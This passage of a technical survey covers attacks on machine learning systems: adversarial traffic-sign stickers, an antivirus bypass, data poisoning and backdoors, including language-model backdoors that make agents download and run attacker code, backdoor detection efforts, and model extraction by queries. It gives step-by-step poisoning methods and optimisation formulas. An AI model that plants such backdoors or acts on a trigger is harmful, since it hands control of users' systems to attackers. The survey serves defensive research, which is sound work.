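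The careful optimisation turned out to be unnecessary, because on this sign the product was easier to fool than McAfee's own classifier, which still worked well with stickers in random places. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera handled such cases. A 2020 car with the latest version did read the sign correctly, although McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla had plans to fix the older cars. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes a statement in which Mobileye also argued that autonomous vehicles would check their cameras against other data, such as crowdsourced maps. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes how a different group later got a false sign notification from another Mobileye product by projecting a sign from a drone.

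Attackers can alter a malicious program more freely than a road sign, because the program only has to keep working, and the change does not have to be small or still work when blurred by a camera. Text added to the end of the program's file, for example, usually does not affect what it does. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber exploited this against Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or safe. They found that the network was strongly biased towards classifying files as safe if they resembled one video game. SC Media traces the bias to a list of the game's programs that Cylance had marked as safe, perhaps to prevent false alarms. When Ashkenazy and Zini added text from the game to malicious files, the product let through all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and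 close to 90% of a sample of 384, according to their post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

Cylance disputed the label "universal bypass" and measured a success rate of 50% in its own tests. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, wrote in its public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), that an attack would take little effort at either rate. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day Skylight published it, and sent customers a patch on 21 July. The patch checked files for signs of tampering, stopped a few features from dominating the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published trick, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers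 enough room to find another. The centre's view seems the safer one, given how many patched or improved defences for image classifiers later failed.

### Why laboratory attacks did worse on commercial sign readers

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports how published attacks performed against commercial systems. Some reliably fooled certain functions of these systems, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than expected.

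Part of the explanation is that these products keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, even if they don't detect it in later frames. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work in every frame as the car approaches. Suppose an attack works in 95% of frames, which researchers would report as a 95% success rate in the laboratory, and the camera takes 30 frames during the approach. If the frames were independent, the chance of the car never detecting the sign would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

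Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If the software mistakes a picture for a speed limit sign in only 5% of frames, and one frame is enough, the false sign enters memory 79% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring ones look alike, and a product may wait for several detections before it accepts a sign. These factors change the numbers, but they don't remove the difference between hiding a sign and faking one.

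A hiding attack that fails at walking pace might still work in ordinary traffic, because a faster approach gives the software fewer chances to spot the sign. A camera taking 30 frames a second records about 400 frames over the last 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 40 at 50 mph.

Another obstacle is that carmakers rarely publish their networks, so attackers usually have to design an attack on a different network, and it may not transfer to the car's. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier sign-faking attack that succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for, but less than 5% of the time on most others.

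Fooling a car's detector may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect when the full system of tracking, planning and control was running.

### Vehicle tests in 2025 and 2026

Ma and colleagues then designed an attack that avoids most of these obstacles. They used an image generator to make pictures that people see as street art or logos but detectors classify as traffic signs. The average success rate was 82.7% across eight detectors, only one of which was used to build the attack. They also drove two production cars of unnamed brands past printed pictures, ten times in each set-up. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing in 97% of runs. After each run, they moved the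 car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a success in one run could not affect the next.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result. Ma and colleagues faked signs, which memory makes easier, but memory protects a car against attacks that hide signs. The newer test also took place on one sunny afternoon, and success meant only that a sign appeared on the car's display. The team tested braking in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Older attacks never made the car stop, because it recognised their patterns too late.

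Of 121 people, 21% took the pictures for the real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign, and only 41% thought such an image likely to appear in daily life. In a further experiment, when the generator left out the lettering, only 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, but a detector recognised it 82% of the time. Leaving out the shape reduced the detector's rate to 62%. These results support the theory of Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on real evidence that people weigh differently.

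Attackers may not need a specially designed pattern. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) began with 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car at night through a Tesla Model 3's front camera and ran the video through open-source detectors. With the car's emergency lights off, the detectors identified it with more than 90% confidence. With the lights flashing, their confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 40%, low enough for them to stop detecting the car. Software that follows objects from frame to frame did not solve the problem.

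Feldman and colleagues didn't have access to Tesla's own detector, so they can't say whether this caused the crashes. Investigators have named driver distraction as a primary cause. The US road-safety regulator told the researchers it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing lights. Tesla thanked them but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its bug bounty programme.

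Attacks published in 2026 are designed to give the attacker more control or to be harder to notice. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes patches that control a vehicle's steering rather than just causing errors. On a physical test platform, the steering followed whichever patch a phone screen was showing. The researchers had optimised the patches over changes in brightness, contrast, size and blur, so the averaging method from 2017 still works on driving networks. Karame (2026) presents a way to project infrared patterns onto traffic signs. Many cameras register infrared light but people cannot see it, so a driver would see nothing wrong with the sign.

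### Protecting the system around the model

Nobody can make the network fully reliable, so engineers also try to limit the damage when it fails. The simplest method is to clean the camera image before the network processes it. Ma and colleagues tried JPEG compression, adding noise and several kinds of smoothing. Strong settings stopped some of their adversarial images, but not all.

Other programs look for suspicious regions and remove them. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but it also reduced the detection of real traffic signs to 4%. NAPGuard preserved 97% of real signs but let the attack succeed 83% of the time. When an attacker makes a picture look natural, a filter strict enough to remove it also removes real signs.

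Anderson describes a broader approach in which the designer makes the vision system less sensitive, so that it is harder to spoof, and adds radar and ultrasonic sensors so that the car relies on it less. At least one vision system used in cars worked this way in 2020. But lower sensitivity also makes real signs easier to hide. Suppose a detector reports a sign whenever its score exceeds 0.5, a fake scores 0.7, and a real sign scores 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.8 rejects the fake, but an attacker who can lower the real sign's score by 0.2 can now hide it, which would have failed at the old threshold. An informed attacker therefore switches from faking signs to hiding them. The network in the Tesla lane tests had the opposite setting. It was good at finding damaged lines, so hiding lines from it was hard but getting it to detect fake ones was easy.

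Extra sensors help most when they measure the same thing in a different way. Radar can detect a truck that the camera has missed, so an attacker has to fool both at once. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* mentions earlier work that deceived a Tesla Model S about the distance of obstacles by attacking its camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors, which shows that each kind of sensor has its own weaknesses. Still, fooling several sensors consistently on a moving car is much harder than putting tape on a road sign. According to Feldman and colleagues, some manufacturers are giving up this advantage by moving to cameras alone.

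Radar cannot read speed limits or see painted lines. The Tesla in the lane tests had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but it steered using only the lane lines its camera detected. A map is the natural second source for speed limits, as Mobileye suggested. Its value depends on what the car does when the map and camera disagree. If the car always obeys the lower limit, tape that turns 35 into 85 has no effect, but a false 5 km/h sign still slows the car. If the car always trusts the map, it ignores false signs but also genuine temporary limits at roadworks. Crowdsourced data can also be false. Anderson recalls that in 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam wherever he went.

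The equivalent defence for malware is to add other kinds of filter, as the CERT Coordination Center recommended. This works fairly well even against an attacker who knows about it. Text added to the end of a malicious file may change a neural network's score, but it doesn't change the malicious code, so a filter that searches for known pieces of that code will still find them. To get past both filters, the attacker has to rewrite the program, which takes more skill. New, uncatalogued malware would still get past the code-matching filter.

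As an alternative to making the classifier less sensitive, Anderson proposes making one component deliberately fragile, so that an attack sets off an alarm. The car then switches to a cautious mode, driving slowly or stopping until a person takes over. His group experimented with networks trained to avoid certain "taboo" outputs and internal values. If an input produces one, the system flags a possible attack.

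An attacker who knows about the alarm could search for a pattern that fools the main network without triggering it. Carlini and Wagner beat ten detectors of adversarial examples in 2017, and Anderson offers no results showing that taboo values would do better. A secret set of taboos that differs from car to car would make the search harder, especially for someone without access to the target. The attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose, which should be easy because it is built to be fragile. A pattern that makes every passing car stop on a motorway is dangerous even if no car misreads a sign.

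False alarms are a problem even when nobody attacks. If the alarm wrongly fires at one sign in 100,000, and each car passes 100 signs a day, a fleet of a million cars will have 1,000 false alarms daily. These create pressure to switch the system off. Anderson recounts that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking, to prevent erratic behaviour, before one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. An alarm that slows the car a little would be easier to tolerate than one that stops it, and would give an attacker less to gain.

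### Why not just remove the sign?

A common objection to this research is that a vandal can cover a stop sign or take it down, which works on every make of car, requires no mathematics, and also fools human drivers. The objection is strong against attacks that hide signs. Published attacks did much worse than expected on commercial systems, whereas covering the sign would presumably work every time. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since storms and collisions also remove them. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* adds that a self-driving car that misses a covered stop sign will still sense crossing traffic and brake.

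The objection is weaker when the attacker wants a car to see something false. A fake speed limit sign is also easy to put up, but people will notice it and may report it. Ma and colleagues point out that their pictures could go on a T-shirt, a billboard or the back of a van, without anyone touching a real sign. They also argue that such pictures break no traffic rules, though this would hardly protect someone who used one to cause a crash. There was also no equally simple alternative to the markers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane, because repainting a junction takes longer and attracts attention.

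The objection fails for malware filters, because an attacker usually can't remove the filter from a computer before getting into it. But the attacker can get a copy of the product, test files against it in private, and then use a successful trick on every customer's machine, whereas tape on a road sign can affect only the cars that drive past.

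## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The attacks described so far do not change the trained model. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the training process, so the fault is already in the model's parameters when the product ships.

Attackers who poison training data can have three different aims. Some want to lower the model's overall accuracy until it is useless. Some want to cause a single chosen error, such as making a spam filter block one competitor's emails, and try to leave everything else unchanged. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer to any input that carries a chosen trigger. A developer will probably notice a general loss of accuracy during testing. Single errors and backdoors are much harder to notice, because an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain the one chosen input and won't contain the trigger.

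### Systems that learn from their users

Some products train on data that the public supplies. The spammers Anderson describes marked their own junk mail "not spam". They didn't have to break into anything, because the webmail companies let every account holder label messages. Suppose the word "refinance" appears in 900 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones in a filter's training data, so 90% of the messages containing it are spam. If spammers send themselves 800 more messages containing the word and mark them all as legitimate, the figure falls to 50% and the word no longer helps the filter identify spam.

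The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to chat with young Americans and learn from the conversations. Users set out to teach it abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Tay is only partly an example of poisoning, because some of the worst messages came from a command that made it repeat whatever a user typed, which required no learning. Whether it was learning or repeating, Tay took in material from strangers before anyone at Microsoft had checked it.

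### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Spammers can work by trial and error. A more careful attacker can treat the choice of poison as an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

max over P of A(θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ Σ J(θ, x, y), summed over all (x, y) in D and P

D is the clean training data, P is the poison, J is the loss and θ* is the set of parameters that training produces. The inner level is the developer's ordinary training, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss on D and P together. The outer level is the attacker's choice of P. A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's aim. It could be the average loss on test data, the probability of the wrong answer on one chosen input, or that probability averaged over many inputs that carry a trigger. Unlike in adversarial training, the attacker moves first and has to predict how the poison will affect training.

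The direct way to solve this, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), is to train a model on the current poison, use the result to improve the poison, and repeat. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this for a simple kind of classifier in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). They used the known mathematical properties of a trained support vector machine to calculate how moving one poisoned point would change the test error, then moved the point in the direction that increased it. Deep networks have no such shortcut, so each improvement to the poison would mean training a whole network again. Many attacks therefore choose the poison with a rule of thumb that needs less computation.

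### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, needed very little optimisation. They assumed that a customer pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one, and checks it only by measuring its accuracy. Their attack on a classifier of handwritten digits went as follows:

1. Choose a trigger. They used a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image of a digit.
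2. Copy a random share of the training images and add the trigger to each copy.
3. Give each copy a false label. In one version, every digit got the label of the next digit up.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network in the usual way, adjusting settings such as the step size if the training error does not settle.
5. Hand over the network.

The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, so it would have passed the customer's test. It gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99% of the time when the trigger was present. The attack still worked when the altered copies made up only 10% of the training set.

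Gu and colleagues then put a backdoor in a detector of US road signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a detector without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. An attacker who plants a backdoor can pick any object and train the network to respond to it, whereas the stickers in Eykholt and colleagues' attack had to carry a pattern calculated for a particular network.

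The hypothetical carmaker that buys part of its camera network from a supplier is exposed to this attack even if it retrains the network itself. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs, kept the layers that extract visual features, and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs but 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present. A network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when shown the same trigger. When the attackers multiplied the weights into the units that responded to the trigger by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and dropped by 6.6 points on clean ones. After retraining, the trigger still caused errors but no longer determined which wrong label the network gave.

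### Poison with correct labels

Mislabelled pictures, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit", are easy to spot if anybody looks. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, then used it to score a training set of 50,000 in which 100 were poisoned in the BadNets manner. About 20 of the 300 pictures whose labels scored as least plausible were poisoned, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person checking the 300 lowest-scoring pictures would very likely have discovered the attack.

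Clean-label poisoning avoids this because every poisoned example looks correctly labelled. It also suits an attacker with no say over the labels, who can leave pictures on the web and wait for someone to collect and label them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it to cause one chosen error. Say the attacker wants a network to call one particular photograph of a fish, t, a dog. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, b, and looks for a poison image p:

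p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of values in the network's last layer before the output. The first term pulls the poison's values towards those of the fish. The second keeps the poison looking like the dog, so people label it "dog". When the developer retrains the network to classify the poison as a dog, the boundary between the classes has to move, and the network usually then classifies the fish as a dog too, because its values are close to the poison's.

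Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison image among 1,801 training pictures. It succeeded every time, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. But these tests retrained only the network's last layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures, so the network could fit every picture, however unusual. When all layers were retrained, the early layers changed so that the network represented the poison image like the other dog images again, while its representation of the target stayed the same. The attack then needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10.

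That network also began from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) returned to the two-level problem and approximated it well enough to produce the first successful clean-label poisons for deep networks trained from scratch. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) extended this to full-size ImageNet. Its method adjusts correctly labelled poison images until their training gradient points the same way as the gradient that would teach the network the attacker's chosen error. Each training step that fits the poison then also moves the network towards that error, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate the full training run.

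Correct labels also make backdoors harder to plant. Turner and colleagues first put the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the target class, such as birds labelled "bird". Even when they did this to 25% of the pictures, the backdoor worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The network could recognise the birds without the trigger, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger. They then made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the trigger became the easiest clue left in the picture. They did this either by blending the birds towards another class with an image generator or by running PGD against a separate network. *Narcissus* (2022) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor knowing only some typical examples of the target class and poisoning only 0.05% of the training set.

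### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, each participant, such as a phone or a car, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a server, which averages them across participants. The server cannot inspect the data, and a participant can send any values.

A backdoor trained on one device normally disappears when the server averages that device's update with the others. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) shows that an attacker can prevent this by scaling up the update. Suppose the server averages 100 updates and the attacker wants to raise one parameter by 1. If the model has nearly finished training, the other 99 participants send changes close to zero, so the attacker sends a change of 100 and the average is about 1. Doing this for every parameter replaces the shared model with approximately the attacker's model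 in a single round.

A change 100 times larger than the others is easy to spot, and the server can refuse it or cap its size if it can see individual updates, which some systems hide to protect privacy. Smaller scaling factors also worked well for the attacker, who may therefore be able to stay under a cap. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacing the model outright as effective but less realistic than adding the backdoor over many rounds.

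### Backdoors in language models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, large language models learn to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, and that larger models were therefore harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

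The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. The researchers counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

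The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. One of these experiments taught a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples mixed in.

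The result removes one reason for thinking that size alone protects a model, but producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. In its account of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. A separate test used a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

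Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) with a much more dangerous backdoor, which makes the agent download a program from the attacker's web address and run it. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on that company's machines.

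| Model size | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers measured these figures after all training had finished, so post-training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. The figures overstate how often the attack works in a single run, because the researchers ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command even once. A request that produced the command in 8% of runs would count as a success about 93% of the time. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs.

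The attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker writes the poison. The figures in the table come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update which mentions that a certain path now starts a certain download. Documents that acted out the behaviour as a conversation between a user and an assistant achieved only 3.2% with the file path on the largest model. This makes filtering the data harder, because the more effective poison also looks more like normal text.

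The new study does not show that 250 documents could plant such a backdoor. In a single run with the rare string, 2,500 documents made the 4-billion-parameter agent issue the command on 1.4% of requests. The results in the table come from poisoning 0.1% of the training data, which is around 500,000 documents, or 200 times as many. That many would be hard to slip past a developer, though the web offers many places to put them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that earlier work concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern collection. The paper instead studies text that outsiders add to other people's web pages.

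### The defences of around 2020

A developer who holds the training data can try to remove poisoned examples before they do harm. The simplest method is Turner and colleagues' filter, which looks for implausible labels. It works against mislabelled examples, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still counts among the easiest poisons to find. Clean-label attacks are designed to get past this filter.

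*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) describes a way to find poisoned pictures by looking inside a trained network. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, records its internal values for every picture in a class, and finds the direction in which those values vary most. If some "speed limit" pictures are really stop signs with a trigger, their values tend to cluster at one end of that direction. The developer removes the most extreme pictures and retrains the network. This often removed every poisoned example, and brought errors on triggered pictures to within 1% of those of a clean network.

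*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a later attack that evaded the spectral method. It slightly changes correctly labelled pictures from the target class so that the network's internal values for them resemble those for pictures with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training set. In a class of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, the spectral method flagged 135. For most of the pairs of classes tested, it caught none of the poisoned pictures, whereas picking 135 at random would have caught about 17.

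A company that buys a trained network has no training data to filter. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network itself. For each class, it uses gradient descent to search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every picture to that class. In a road-sign classifier without a backdoor, it takes a large patch to make every sign register as a speed limit. If a patch the size of a Post-it is enough for one class and no other, that class probably has a backdoor. The defender can then retrain the network on pictures that carry the recovered patch and the right labels.

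The search assumes that the trigger is a small patch that works on pictures of every class. Di Tang and colleagues soon evaded it with a trigger that works only on pictures from one class. A trigger that changes the colours of the whole picture, like a photo filter, has no small patch to find. The BadNets version that makes the network label each digit as the next one should also be hard to detect, because the triggered pictures don't all end up in the same class.

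Pruning aims to remove a backdoor by running clean images through the network and deleting the units that stay inactive. It relies on an observation by Gu and colleagues that backdoored networks contain units that respond only to the trigger. "Fine-Pruning", a 2018 paper co-written by two of the BadNets researchers, helped develop this defence but also showed that an attacker can defeat pruning alone by making the backdoor share units with normal recognition. The paper therefore added a round of retraining on clean data and called the combination fine-pruning.

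Partitioning the data, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020, is the only method here that comes with a proof. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of, for example, 250 groups according to its content. The developer trains a separate network on each group, and the networks vote on the answer. One poisoned example can corrupt only one network. If "stop" gets 140 votes and the runner-up gets 90, each corrupted network can narrow the gap by at most two, so 24 poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, where each network had too few images to learn from. Nobody has broken the guarantee, but most attacks use more than nine poisoned images per 50,000.

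### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to find out whether inspecting a finished model could reveal a backdoor. From 2020, competing teams built detectors, and NIST tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, starting with image classifiers and ending with language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

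The teams settled on two approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but worked less well as models grew. The other reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, which takes far more computing but was arguably more successful. The detectors tended to overfit to the models the teams had practised on, and a method for images often failed on text. They also flagged clean models that had learned shortcuts on their own, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. These alarms were only partly false, because an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger.

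Unreliable backdoors were sometimes harder to find. In one round with language models, four detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On a small set of models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, detectors performed almost as well on weaker triggers. A weak trigger can be enough for an attacker who gets many tries, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

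Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem. Some repairs made the backdoor less effective while preserving normal accuracy, but Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They also regard traditional detection as computationally infeasible for large language models.

Work from later in 2026 suggests this is too pessimistic for some backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that reads only the weights of a fine-tuned model, without running it, and ranks one word or word fragment of the trigger above everything else in the vocabulary. The test still succeeded on 12 of 14 models whose attackers had avoided changing the layers it reads, and on 10 of 12 whose attackers had tried to camouflage those layers. These backdoors were planted during fine-tuning, so the test may not work on ones planted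 during pretraining.

Other methods depend heavily on the kind of trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two older detectors that examine a model's internal values did well on a simple trigger but were close to random on one that depended on context, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect on both. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another scanner's main assumption, that a model left to write freely will reproduce poisoned training data it has memorised. The model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of its 512 outputs was related to it.

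### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors are impossible to find in any practical amount of time, however good the scanner, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make tiny changes to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

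One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a checker to the model that reverses the decision when the last digits of the numbers in an application form a valid signature. A bank that can only submit applications will never find one that triggers the reversal, unless it can forge signatures. If it can read the model's weights, it may find the checker. A second construction stays hidden even from a bank that has the weights and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training method exactly, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that the method starts from. So far the proof covers only simple models, including networks with a single layer of hidden units.

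The proof means that a buyer cannot rely on inspection to clear a model from an untrusted supplier. It also affects certified defences. If someone could plant such a backdoor through a training method that normally yields robust classifiers, the backdoored model would look exactly like a robust one but have an adversarial example near every input. No fast verifier could then certify the honestly trained model every time, because that would distinguish it from the backdoored one.

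The proof does not apply to an attacker who only poisons data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if the secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through labelled examples, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with access to the model and the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning the data.

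Kaneko tested this on four language models. With a learnable secret rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' copies with 85% to 93%. With a rule of the kind used in cryptography, accuracy fell to chance for both. Defenders would have difficulty getting that many examples. A carmaker investigating one strange crash, for instance, has only one possible trigger.

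Goldwasser and colleagues look for ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A few more rounds of training don't remove their signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be. A supplier could also prove that it ran the agreed training with random numbers it did not choose, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. For agents that type commands, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

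## Queries that copy a model, reveal its training data or slow it down

Attackers need some influence over training to poison a model, but anyone with an account can query a deployed one. Attackers can use queries to find adversarial examples, and also to copy the model, learn about the records it was trained on, or tie up the computers that run it.

### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction is easiest against logistic regression, a classifier that works like a single unit of a neural network with an S-shaped curve and returns a probability. With two inputs, it has three unknown numbers, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b:

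p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

An attacker can undo the curve, because ln(p / (1 − p)) equals the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Three queries are then enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −2 |

The attacker now has a complete copy of the model. For the input (1, 1), the copy computes a total of −1 and a probability of 0.269, as the original would, and the attacker doesn't have to pay for the query.

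Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the same method on larger models. Copying a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however many records its owner trained it on. Copying their two-class models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also copied a ten-class digit classifier hosted by Amazon, using 650 queries for its 650 parameters, in 70 seconds. They had trained these target models themselves, as Papernot's group did in its tests of substitute models. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) credits Tramèr and colleagues with introducing model extraction, although Lowd and Meek had recovered simple spam filters from the labels the filters returned years earlier.

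Tramèr and colleagues copied neural networks by using gradient descent to fit a second network to the probabilities the original returned, because a neural network has no formula that an attacker can simply invert. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Gradient descent can settle on parameters that fit the collected answers but give different answers from the original on other inputs.

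No set of queries can identify a model's exact parameters, because different parameters can produce identical outputs. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every output unchanged. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes three goals. A copy has high accuracy if it does the task well, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. It is functionally equivalent if it agrees with the original on every possible input. A thief who wants a free product needs only accuracy, but fidelity helps an attacker who plans to use the copy to build adversarial examples.

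An attacker can make an accurate copy of a model with few queries. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues had a target network label 250 pictures and trained a copy that was 88.0% accurate. With 4,000 labels, the copy reached 93.3%, compared with 95.75% for the target. The copy also learned from the rest of the 50,000 training pictures without labels, so this attacker already had most of the owner's data.

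They gained much less from a target trained on a billion Instagram photographs. Their best copy, trained on the target's answers for about 130,000 ImageNet pictures, put the right class among its top five guesses 86.2% of the time. The same design trained on ImageNet's own labels scored 85.1%, and the target scored 97.2%.

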